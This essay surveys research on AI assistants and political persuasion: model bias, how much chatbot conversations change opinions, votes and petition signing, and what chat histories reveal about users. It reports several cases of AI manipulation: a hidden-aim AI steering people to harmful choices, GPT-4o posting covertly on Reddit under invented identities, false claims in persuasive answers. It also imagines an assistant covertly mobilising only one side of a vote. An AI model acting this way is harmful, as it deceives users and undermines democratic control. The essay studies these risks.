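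Governments have needed their citizens' taxes, labour and military service, and this has given citizens some power over them. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might also become less accountable. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. Attempts to prevent this could backfire. For instance, a government that shielded its citizens from AI-driven culture would gain power over what they hear, and so over the voters who are supposed to control it.

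Much of *Gradual Disempowerment* concerns AI that can replace people throughout the economy and the state, rather than assistants. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument about culture depends less on that progress, since assistants already summarise and rewrite much of what people read. But it mainly predicts that people will become less able to correct the course of events, which could happen without opinion moving consistently in any direction.

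### Whether the effects cancel out

The result of a referendum does depend on which way voters are pushed. If an assistant tells the baker that inspections are a nuisance and tells a keen supporter of the law that they are essential, both may become more certain and neither will change their vote. Barnes thought it most likely that assistants would learn to give each user good arguments for what they already think and weak versions of the other side's arguments. She expected this to polarise the population further, which is bad for compromise but doesn't make either side win.

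Random errors would largely cancel. Suppose an assistant changes the votes of 20,000 people, and each is equally likely to move to Yes or to No, independently of the others. The difference in size between the two groups will usually be under 300. If 60% move to No instead, the difference is about 4,000.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) offers some evidence that such shifts cancel out. It tested how models' answers about international conflicts changed when users stated their nationality. The answers changed considerably, but rarely in a consistent direction. With GPT-OSS-20B, for example, 23% of the comparisons shifted towards the user's country and 20% away from it. Only one of the seven models listed, Qwen3.5-397B, showed a statistically significant net shift towards the user's side. But the test measures differences between users, so it would miss a lean that a model shows equally to everyone.

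Users of the same model are exposed to the same biases, and there is good evidence that models have them. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, told nine language models to turn arguments on contested topics into posts, and to improve existing posts, without changing the meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism, and the shifts were largely similar across companies. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) also found that most pairs of models are biased in the same direction, especially when both come from the same developer. Switching to a rival assistant may therefore correct less of the bias than one would hope.

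A small lean can also grow as people influence one another. In the model used by Tsirtsis and colleagues, opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each person repeatedly averages their original opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions their contacts appear to hold, with weight 1 − λ. AI editing moves every expressed opinion a fraction p of the way towards a fixed point. If λ is the same for everyone and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion equals the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)p).

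If the average opinion is 0.5, the AI pulls towards 0.7, and p = 0.1, one round of editing moves the average by 0.02. If people give their original opinion a weight of only 0.1, the shift eventually grows to about 0.095. If they give it a weight of 0.6, the shift ends up at about 0.013, which is smaller than after the first round. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial bias. However, the simulated users never become suspicious of the edited posts.

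A single sentence in a developer's standing instructions can tilt a chatbot's answers in the same direction for many users. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied how Grok, xAI's chatbot, explains people's posts on X. It backed up anti-abortion posts more often than posts supporting abortion rights. They traced this to an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives", and without it the bias was no longer statistically significant. The instruction doesn't mention abortion, but it tilted what readers were told about the subject, whatever its author intended.

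The lean varies with the model, the language and the type of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study that placed 96.3% of models in the libertarian-left quarter of a political questionnaire, but also work suggesting that Chinese models favour centralised government and Western ones liberal democracy. Asking a question in Russian instead of Ukrainian can reverse how a model frames the answer. As the title suggests, models that look progressive on abstract questions may be more centrist on actual policies. These differences could make biases cancel out across the world, but less so within one country, where most voters read the same language and use the same few assistants.

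Users' ratings might push chatbots toward one side of a debate over AI laws without anyone planning it. A commenter on Barnes's essay asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, five times about a bill to stop chatbots from persuading people. By the commenter's count, two answers supported the bill, two opposed it and one was confused. Over millions of conversations, answers like these would roughly cancel out. The commenter expected users' rewards to shift the balance, and guessed that users would reward chatbots that talked about their feelings and pleaded against such bills. People attached to an assistant may disagree about taxes and abortion, but many of them could agree that nobody should interfere with it.

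## The case that people and politics resist

A slant in an AI's answers, whether deliberate or accidental, matters only if it changes what people think or do. Sceptics doubt that it would change much. In their view, people are wary of anyone who tries to influence them, pay little attention to politics, and also listen to friends and rival campaigns. They also think experiments on AI persuasion make it look easier than it is.

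### Wariness of untrusted sources

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research agency CNRS, thinks people are much harder to fool than is commonly believed. In an early 2024 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that communication lasts in a species only if both sides benefit from it on average. If listening regularly harmed them, listeners would evolve to ignore what they heard, much as cave animals lose their sight. Chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another, and they generally ignore someone who points to help them find something. Humans rely on one another's information for almost everything, and Mercier argues that they could become so open to it only because they also became good at checking it.

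Psychologists call this checking epistemic vigilance. As Mercier describes it, people compare a claim with what they already believe and tend to reject it if it doesn't fit. They may still accept it if they can follow a good argument for it, or if they trust the speaker. Trust depends on whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and has any reason to hide it. For example, Mercier wouldn't believe his own brother's advice to fold in a poker game. Advertisements and party broadcasts usually do badly on these checks because they leave no time for argument and come from someone with something to gain.

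Wearing people down doesn't seem to make them easier to persuade. According to Mercier, people who are too tired or distracted to judge a claim mostly keep the view they had. In the Korean War, captors who starved and beat prisoners while making them read Mao converted almost nobody. Barnes, who worries far more about AI persuasion, accepts that the evolutionary argument holds for short encounters with a party people don't trust.

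But many people do trust their assistant, and Mercier's theory suggests why. The nurse who asks about the inspection law has probably had hundreds of useful answers from the assistant, which has no obvious stake in how a nurse votes. It can also argue at any length and respond to objections. The theory predicts that people will often believe such a source.

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) argues that people provisionally accept what they hear unless they find a reason to doubt the speaker. A person who explains something complicated fluently has usually studied it, and a person who listens patiently usually cares. A language model can easily produce fluent, attentive answers whether or not they are right. Maynard offers this as a hypothesis and notes that vigilance is partly learned. People came to discount advertising over the twentieth century and might learn to discount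 chatbots too, but they would need some sign to learn from, and an answer that is accurate but one-sided gives them very little.

Mercier also concedes that people check claims less carefully when a mistake would have no consequences for them. He has in mind beliefs that people profess but barely act on, such as most conspiracy theories. Views on public policy can be similar. Being wrong about the inspection law would hardly change the nurse's life, because one vote almost never decides a referendum. So people may be least vigilant about the questions that matter for political steering.

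### Getting people to listen

The sceptics' best argument against most predictions of AI propaganda is that people have limited attention. Mercier points out that the internet already has more articles on any subject than anyone will read, so another thousand make no difference. A campaign can pay a few thousand dollars for an opinion piece, but it will have to spend a lot more to get people to read it on Facebook. He guesses that one in a hundred of those who click would finish it.

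In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He says that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A chatbot's replies cost very little, so most of the $48 to $75 presumably goes on finding people to talk to.

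If AI is highly persuasive, its effects should be visible by now. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for them in the 2026 American midterms and in foreign influence operations and found almost none. One campaign had a chatbot text voters, and only 1.7% replied.

In all of these cases, outsiders are trying to interrupt people. The nurse would probably delete a text from a campaign's chatbot, but might open an assistant an hour later and ask it about the same law. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found that 65% of American adults had used an AI platform in the past week.

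Mercier himself thinks long conversations can change minds. He expects the philosopher Peter Singer would convince far more readers if he could answer each one's objections in person. But he couldn't see how anyone would do this on a large scale, because people don't have the time. He also said he knew little about language models. More than a billion people now find time to talk to one, so this part of his argument is weaker now, though they may not be talking about politics.

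### How often people bring up politics

People mostly use assistants for practical purposes. According to Tech Digest, a study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations found that 77% were for finding information, practical guidance or help with writing. This doesn't rule out political questions, but other data suggest there are few.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by the newsletter Free Systems, examined figures that Anthropic had released on Claude conversations in April and May 2026. It found that politics made up about 0.5% of conversations in the United States and ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. At that rate, someone who started five conversations a day would bring up politics about nine times a year. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

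*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found a higher share, 3.9% of 4.3 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025, using a broad definition that included help with government forms and complaints to public agencies. The share ranged by source from 3.3% on a service that offered free access to ChatGPT to 18.7% among conversations that users had chosen to publish. None of these collections represents users in general. In all of them, people asked for information or help with documents far more often than they gave an opinion.

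Surveys also show that few Americans use chatbots for political information. In September 2025, 53% said they never used language models to inform themselves about politics, and 14% said they did so several times a week, according to Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information*. Another survey, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, found that 15% were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates and 58% were very unlikely to. Age limits the effect further, because older Americans vote at the highest rates but are less likely to use ChatGPT than the young. Only 19% of those aged 65 and over use it, against 61% of those under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

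These figures suggest that most people don't get political content from assistants every day, but they are less reassuring about the weeks before a vote. The Free Systems analysis compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%.

Some voters also ask for recommendations. The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)* retells how a Californian with 61 candidates for governor to choose from asked Claude which ones fitted his values. A woman in Los Angeles County photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. These are anecdotes, and the 3% figure suggests that such requests are a small minority. But an assistant can influence a vote without recommending anything. The nurse asked only what the inspection law would do, and Anthropic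 would probably class the slanted reply as an explanation in its data.

People are also likely to ask a chatbot when they're undecided. A reader of the Free Systems analysis suggested that information people look for may therefore affect them more than information put in front of them. Another reader uses chatbots to learn about local races that the news doesn't cover, where an assistant's answer could be most of what a voter reads. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board who found that chatbots seemed to have no information about the office. He arranged pages on the election site Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents so that voters who asked would learn there was a race.

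People can also get AI-written accounts of politics without going to a chatbot. In the survey that found 15% likely to consult a chatbot, 62% said they would rely on Google Search, which puts AI-written summaries above many of its results. Nobody seems to know how many political searches produce these summaries.

### Rival messages and other people

An assistant also competes with the other influences on a person's opinions. Mercier thinks opinions change most when an issue stays in the news for years and people keep hearing arguments from family, friends and colleagues. Many people in Western countries became more favourable to gay marriage this way over about forty years. By comparison, canvassers who spent twenty minutes at people's doors discussing trans rights had a small but noticeable effect. If AI makes one side's material more engaging, the other side can use AI too, so Mercier expects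 much of the advantage to cancel out.

Personalised arguments may also spread less easily. People often pick up opinions from someone who has been following the news, and an argument that appeals only to that person is hard to pass on. However, a personalised answer can contain points that anyone could repeat. The AI may have told the baker about compliance costs because the baker had complained about paperwork, but the baker's customers can understand those costs just as well.

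Friends and relatives also have an influence over people that an assistant lacks. Someone who breaks with their family over politics may face conflict at every family dinner, while disagreeing with an assistant has no such consequence. But social ties protect whatever most of a group already believes, including its mistakes. Rushing doubts that the truth will prevail, because people have a poor record of changing their minds when trusted people around them agree with them. Those trusted people may also be using the same assistant.

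Competing messages and social ties should therefore protect people best on old disputes such as abortion, where most voters know what their friends think and have heard the main arguments. They offer less protection on a new and technical question like the inspection law. Few people will have argued about it with friends or family, and there may be little campaigning on either side.

Sceptics can still reply that an assistant will lose people's trust if it misleads them, and will struggle to win it back. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, expects people to trust models less if models give them invented facts. Mercier gives the example of German propagandists in the Second World War, who could no longer get Germans to believe them and so tried to discredit the BBC instead.

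Some users are already cautious. *The Attention Economy Meets AI* reports a 2025 survey of Japanese AI users in their twenties, in which 92% said they did not fully trust AI answers. More than 70% turned to Google when an answer felt incomplete. These figures are weak evidence of caution, since few people would say they fully trust a newspaper either, and Google may show them another AI-written answer. Users who check this way should still catch some plain falsehoods.

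The fear of losing users gives a company good reason to keep its assistant honest, and might restrain an AI that was planning far ahead. It doesn't restrain a bias that training produced by accident and that the company hasn't noticed. Users can't punish the company for that bias until somebody discovers it, and they are more likely to discover an invented fact than a missing one.

### Paid and willing listeners

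The experiments that most alarm people compare AI with skilled humans. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive in conversation. Simon points out that researchers in such studies pay people to talk to a chatbot. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion". The volunteers have already agreed to give the AI their attention, and it can give them long, coherent arguments. They also trust it as a source by default. A canvasser, by contrast, has to get people's attention before they close the door. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has run some of the largest experiments, likewise describes its results as showing what AI can do "under controlled conditions".

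Tadepalli also thinks that people who volunteer probably don't hold their opinions very strongly. This is a guess about their motives, and people with firm views may also want the fee. It is more plausible when the researchers pick the topics, since few volunteers will have thought much about all of them.

The criticism is a convincing reason to doubt that AI will transform election advertising. It is much weaker against the fear about assistants, because people are also easier to persuade when they ask an assistant a question. The nurse chose to ask, expects a few paragraphs in reply, trusts the source and may have no opinion yet. In these respects the experiments are more like ordinary use of an assistant than like a campaign.

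Participants in the experiments may also lose their fee if they leave early, while the nurse can skim the first paragraph of an answer and go back to work. The experimental AI spends the whole conversation trying to change one opinion. An assistant that did that to someone who had asked a simple question would soon seem odd, so a covert slant would have to be milder.

### Forethought's assessment

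In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) tried to weigh the experiments against everything else known about AI persuasion. Linch defines persuasion very broadly, as any attempt to shift people's beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity to get them to do what one wants. This includes deceiving people, building relationships with them, capturing the attention of crowds and inventing new ideologies.

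Linch compares AI's persuasiveness with that of the median person, the median professional at their own job, and the best humans in their fields, such as Bill Clinton talking politics face to face. Superhuman persuasion would exceed all three. Linch's best guess, as of September 2026, is that AI falls between the median person and the median professional.

The experiments alone would suggest a higher place, but Linch gives them less weight because they test a narrow skill in contrived conditions. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, persuaders had 8 to 15 minutes to change someone's mind on a topic chosen in advance. The AI also raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did, but the donations were fractions of a pound. If AI were as good as professionals at persuasion in general, Linch would expect AI persuasion to be more common and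 to have larger effects. Linch therefore trusts an overall impression of its real-world effects more than the limited experimental evidence, with moderate uncertainty.

Experiments can also underestimate how persuasive AI is. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on the forum itself, its accounts reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. It invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch objects to the study's ethics but considers it more realistic than most, because an AI trying to gain power wouldn't follow research ethics either.

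It is reasonable to give real-world effects more weight when judging persuasion as a whole. But AI places lower on Linch's scale partly because it rarely reaches people, and a popular assistant doesn't have that problem. People's impressions of real-world persuasion also come mostly from advertisements, fake accounts and other attempts they can recognise. If an assistant had been slightly favouring one side in private conversations, few people would have noticed, so their impressions would not reflect it. Linch's ranking is therefore a better guide to influence operations than to assistants. The experiments may be a closer comparison for assistants, even though their participants were willing to listen and the conversations were short.

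## How far one conversation moves beliefs and actions

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat by text with an AI instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. A control group chats about something nonpolitical or has no conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

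### Policies and candidates

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest of these projects, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average effect across the versions of the AI tested was about 9 points, and about 15 among people who initially disagreed.

Some of a conversation's persuasive effect comes from the back-and-forth. Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, moved people by 6.9 points, and talking to the model moved them by 3.6 points more than that. But an earlier paper, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

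Views of well-known politicians are harder to change. Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin, Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans to talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100 after three rounds of messages. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

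Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost 4 points towards Harris. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, people moved by up to 10 points towards a candidate they had opposed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Rand, quoted in The Star's *Studies* (2025), said that roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States, but added that stated intentions are not the same as actual votes.

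The same team also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effect reached double digits. This fits the idea that people are easier to persuade on unfamiliar questions, such as the law on inspecting AI systems, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

### Compared with human persuaders

Until recently, AI seemed to be about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, although results varied widely between studies. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Seven of the twelve comparisons tested a single written message rather than a conversation, and most of those seven used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5,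 which were already old.

Newer models have persuaded people more than campaign advertisements have. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments that tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the first, some participants watched a 30 to 60 second video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, while others discussed the policy with a chatbot. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

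The video on the study's other issue, the minimum wage, failed to load, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier experiment. They put it at 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

In the second experiment, which had no advertisement for comparison, the chatbots argued against whatever view each participant already held. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, changing the position of 18.7% more people than in the control group. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 followed at around 15%, and Grok 4 was at 11.8%. These percentages look larger than the effects on a 100-point scale partly because they count people who change category, so someone who moves from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" counts as a whole new supporter.

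The comparison with advertisements was also uneven, because the chatbots in the first experiment typically wrote about 600 words over seven turns, several times what a narrator can say in under a minute. The result indicates what a campaign could expect from each method once it had someone's attention, but not whether an AI argues better than a person who gets the same amount of time.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched participants with either an AI or a human persuader, without revealing which, for text conversations on ten British policy questions. The experiments, including one on donations, covered 18,978 conversations. The AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, more than any group of human persuaders did.

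| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and had about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
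| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the position they were assigned to discuss, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting that position, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups. No individual did reliably better than the AI. The coaching tool let debaters study the instructions given to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterward, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but improved by only about one point, which could be chance.

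These were typed conversations between strangers. The humans couldn't paste in prepared answers or begin typing until their partner had replied. A friend, or a politician talking to a voter in person, might have been more persuasive than the AI.

### The weight of facts

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

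The slower AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how far each group moved opinions. If the claims caused the whole gap between the fast and slow AI, each doubling in their number would have moved opinions about 2.6 points further.

The slowdown also made participants enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood, but their ratings of the arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell by nearly twice as much. In most of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

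In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to use one of eight strategies in each conversation. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points it achieved when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods from political psychology did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on drawing out and listening to the person's experiences.

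Each extra claim went with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than a point.

Post-training could add more. The most successful method used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. For each reply, the AI wrote at least a dozen candidates, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This and related methods raised the effect by up to 51%. A small, freely available model went from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points to models that large companies had already trained heavily.

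How a company trains a model can affect its persuasiveness more than the model's size does. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than Hackenburg and colleagues expected from making a model a hundred times larger. So a company might make an assistant considerably more persuasive with an ordinary update and not know it unless it tested for this.

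The more persuasive versions were generally less accurate. About 81% of all claims in the *Levers* conversations passed a fact-check. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. An AI combining the most effective methods would move opinions by an estimated 16 points, or 26 among people who disagreed at the start, and nearly a third of its claims would be false. Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims, although they were told to stick to the facts.

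The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. A model that tries to give 30 facts in ten minutes may make false claims because it has run out of good ones.

In the experiments with debaters, the AI's false claims were about as persuasive as its true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect lying when a larger share of the claims was false. An AI that wanted to turn voters against the inspection law could therefore make only accurate statements and still be about as persuasive.

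Chen and colleagues provide the main evidence against this account. They copied the instruction to supply facts from the *Levers* study and found no overall benefit. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but nearly halved GPT-5's, from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations moved people most when the AI suggested an action, such as calling a state representative. But the suggestions may be a result of persuasion rather than its cause, since a phone call makes more sense to suggest once the person has started to agree.

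The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent evidence was in a conversation on a scale of 1 to 5, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims. Telling a model to give more information may also have no effect if it already gives plenty. Even so, GPT-5's result shows that adding evidence can backfire, and the 89% figure comes from comparing only 13 group averages. Dense information is still the best explanation for most of the measured change in attitudes, and the evidence that AI persuades people by understanding their psychology is much weaker.

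It isn't clear why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little to the effect, or a long list might look like a strong case to someone who doesn't examine it closely. It might also be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. If so, an AI that already knew the person might need only that argument.

### How much lasts

A month after the *Levers* conversations, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the American experiment on Harris and Trump, about a third remained. Because the effects lasted this long, they are unlikely to be just politeness towards the researchers.

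Most of the effect had gone five to ten months after the conversations. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people who had talked to the AI or to the human experts to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 did. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human experts' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Timing therefore matters a great deal for a campaign that gets each voter's attention once. The nurse in the example asks about the inspection law only weeks before the vote, so the one-month figures apply. An assistant can also return to a subject whenever the user does. It is unknown whether a second and third conversation would add to the effect or only restore what had faded, since none of these experiments measured it.

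### Getting people to act

An opinion about a law has no political effect until the person acts on it, for example by voting or giving money. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Signing meant entering a name and email address and agreeing to hear from the organisation behind the petition. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, conversations with an AI averaging about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

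In the first experiment, participants could also donate part of a bonus payment to the organisation. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI gave about 8p more on average.

The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed the most minds also collected the most signatures. They compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second. The correlations between the two effects were 0.05 and 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 would be none. Neither differed reliably from zero.

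The correlation is across versions of the AI, not across people, so someone's opinion may still affect whether they sign. But it suggests that testing which AI is best at changing opinions won't show which is best at getting people to act, and most of the research described so far measured only opinions.

Even that is open to doubt. With eight strategies to compare, the true correlation in the second experiment could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also did similarly well at collecting signatures, with gains between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, and a correlation is hard to detect when one quantity varies little.

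The researchers have firmer evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. The versions of the AI that participants reported learning more from also changed opinions more, but they didn't collect more signatures. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Asking people to plan exactly when and how they would act raised the signing rate by 21.2 percentage points, and leading them step by step from shared values to a promise raised it by 20.6. Letting the AI choose freely among all the techniques raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

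This is probably because the two outcomes depended on different people. Opinions changed mainly among participants who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. Someone who has always wanted more protection for trees can learn little from another fact about them, but may never have got round to signing anything. Political campaigners likewise distinguish persuading opponents from mobilising supporters. Facts still helped to mobilise people, since even the least effective strategy raised signing by 16.2 percentage points.

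Facts about what an action achieves may be better at getting people to act than facts about the issue. In the last of the experiments with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI explained what donations accomplish, and the people it talked to gave 21p more than the control group, over three times the canvassers' gain of just under 7p. The researchers tested no other strategy, so the result doesn't show that those facts caused the larger donations. Four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

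Signing a petition in a pop-up window or giving away a few pence is much easier than going to vote. But an assistant working to defeat the inspection law might not have to change anyone's mind. It could help people who already opposed the law find their polling station and plan when to go, and do less for its supporters, while each user saw what looked like ordinary help.

### Choices against a person's own interests

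In the experiments above, the AI argued for a political position or a good cause, and the participants didn't obviously lose by agreeing. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied something closer to manipulation. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying more than they needed or blaming themselves for a conflict.

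One group of participants got advice from a neutral AI, a second from an AI with a hidden aim of steering them to a harmful option, and a third from an AI with the same aim plus a set of tactics from the psychology of manipulation. In the financial scenarios, about 60% of decisions shifted to a harmful option with either manipulative AI, compared with 28% or 36% with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional scenarios, about 42% shifted with either manipulative AI, compared with 13% with the neutral one.

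The psychological tactics made no difference to how often people switched to a harmful option. They may have made the manipulation easier to spot. In the financial scenarios, 29% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the AI used the tactics, compared with 13% when it had the hidden aim but didn't use them. Most people in both groups still called the AI helpful.

The experiment was small, and nobody stood to lose real money or a real friend by following bad advice. People might check advice more carefully before an expensive purchase.

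## What knowledge of the individual adds

An AI that knew its user well could pick the argument most likely to convince that person, instead of supplying every fact it can find. Many people who worry about AI assistants assume this would make the assistants far more persuasive. Any gain would depend on how accurately an assistant can read people and how much people differ in what persuades them.

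### What chats give away

People reveal a lot to assistants in passing. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examines complete ChatGPT histories donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work, education, habits or mood. Only 1.5% of those messages revealed political views.

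The researchers then removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender or religion. They had Llama 3.3, a freely available model from Meta, use the remaining messages to guess the age group, gender and country of 1,057 users. They scored the guesses with F1, which reaches its maximum of 1 when a model finds every member of a group and puts no one else in it. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Giving everyone the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When the model settled on the right country or gender, it usually did so within the first 5% of the person's history.

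Many of the model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It classified only half of the women as women, and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in that age group. An assistant that tailored its arguments to these guesses would keep misjudging the same kinds of people.

For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories. These are the F1 scores for each source:

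| Trait | ChatGPT history | Google searches | YouTube searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The scores for gender make the model look more accurate than it is, because 82% of this group were men. Chats revealed more than searches about how people vote, but voting preference was still the hardest trait to infer from chats. A newer model might do better.

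Assistants infer a user's politics more easily when the user talks about politics directly. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users made four political statements and then asked the assistant to place them on a scale from 0 to 10. On the three topics with five levels of opinion, every assistant put the users in the right order. Real people are less consistent than a script, and Jain and Park (2025) collected two weeks of everyday conversations from 38 of them for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Those users said the models had inferred their political views correctly about half the time, according to *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an account of the study by MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department.

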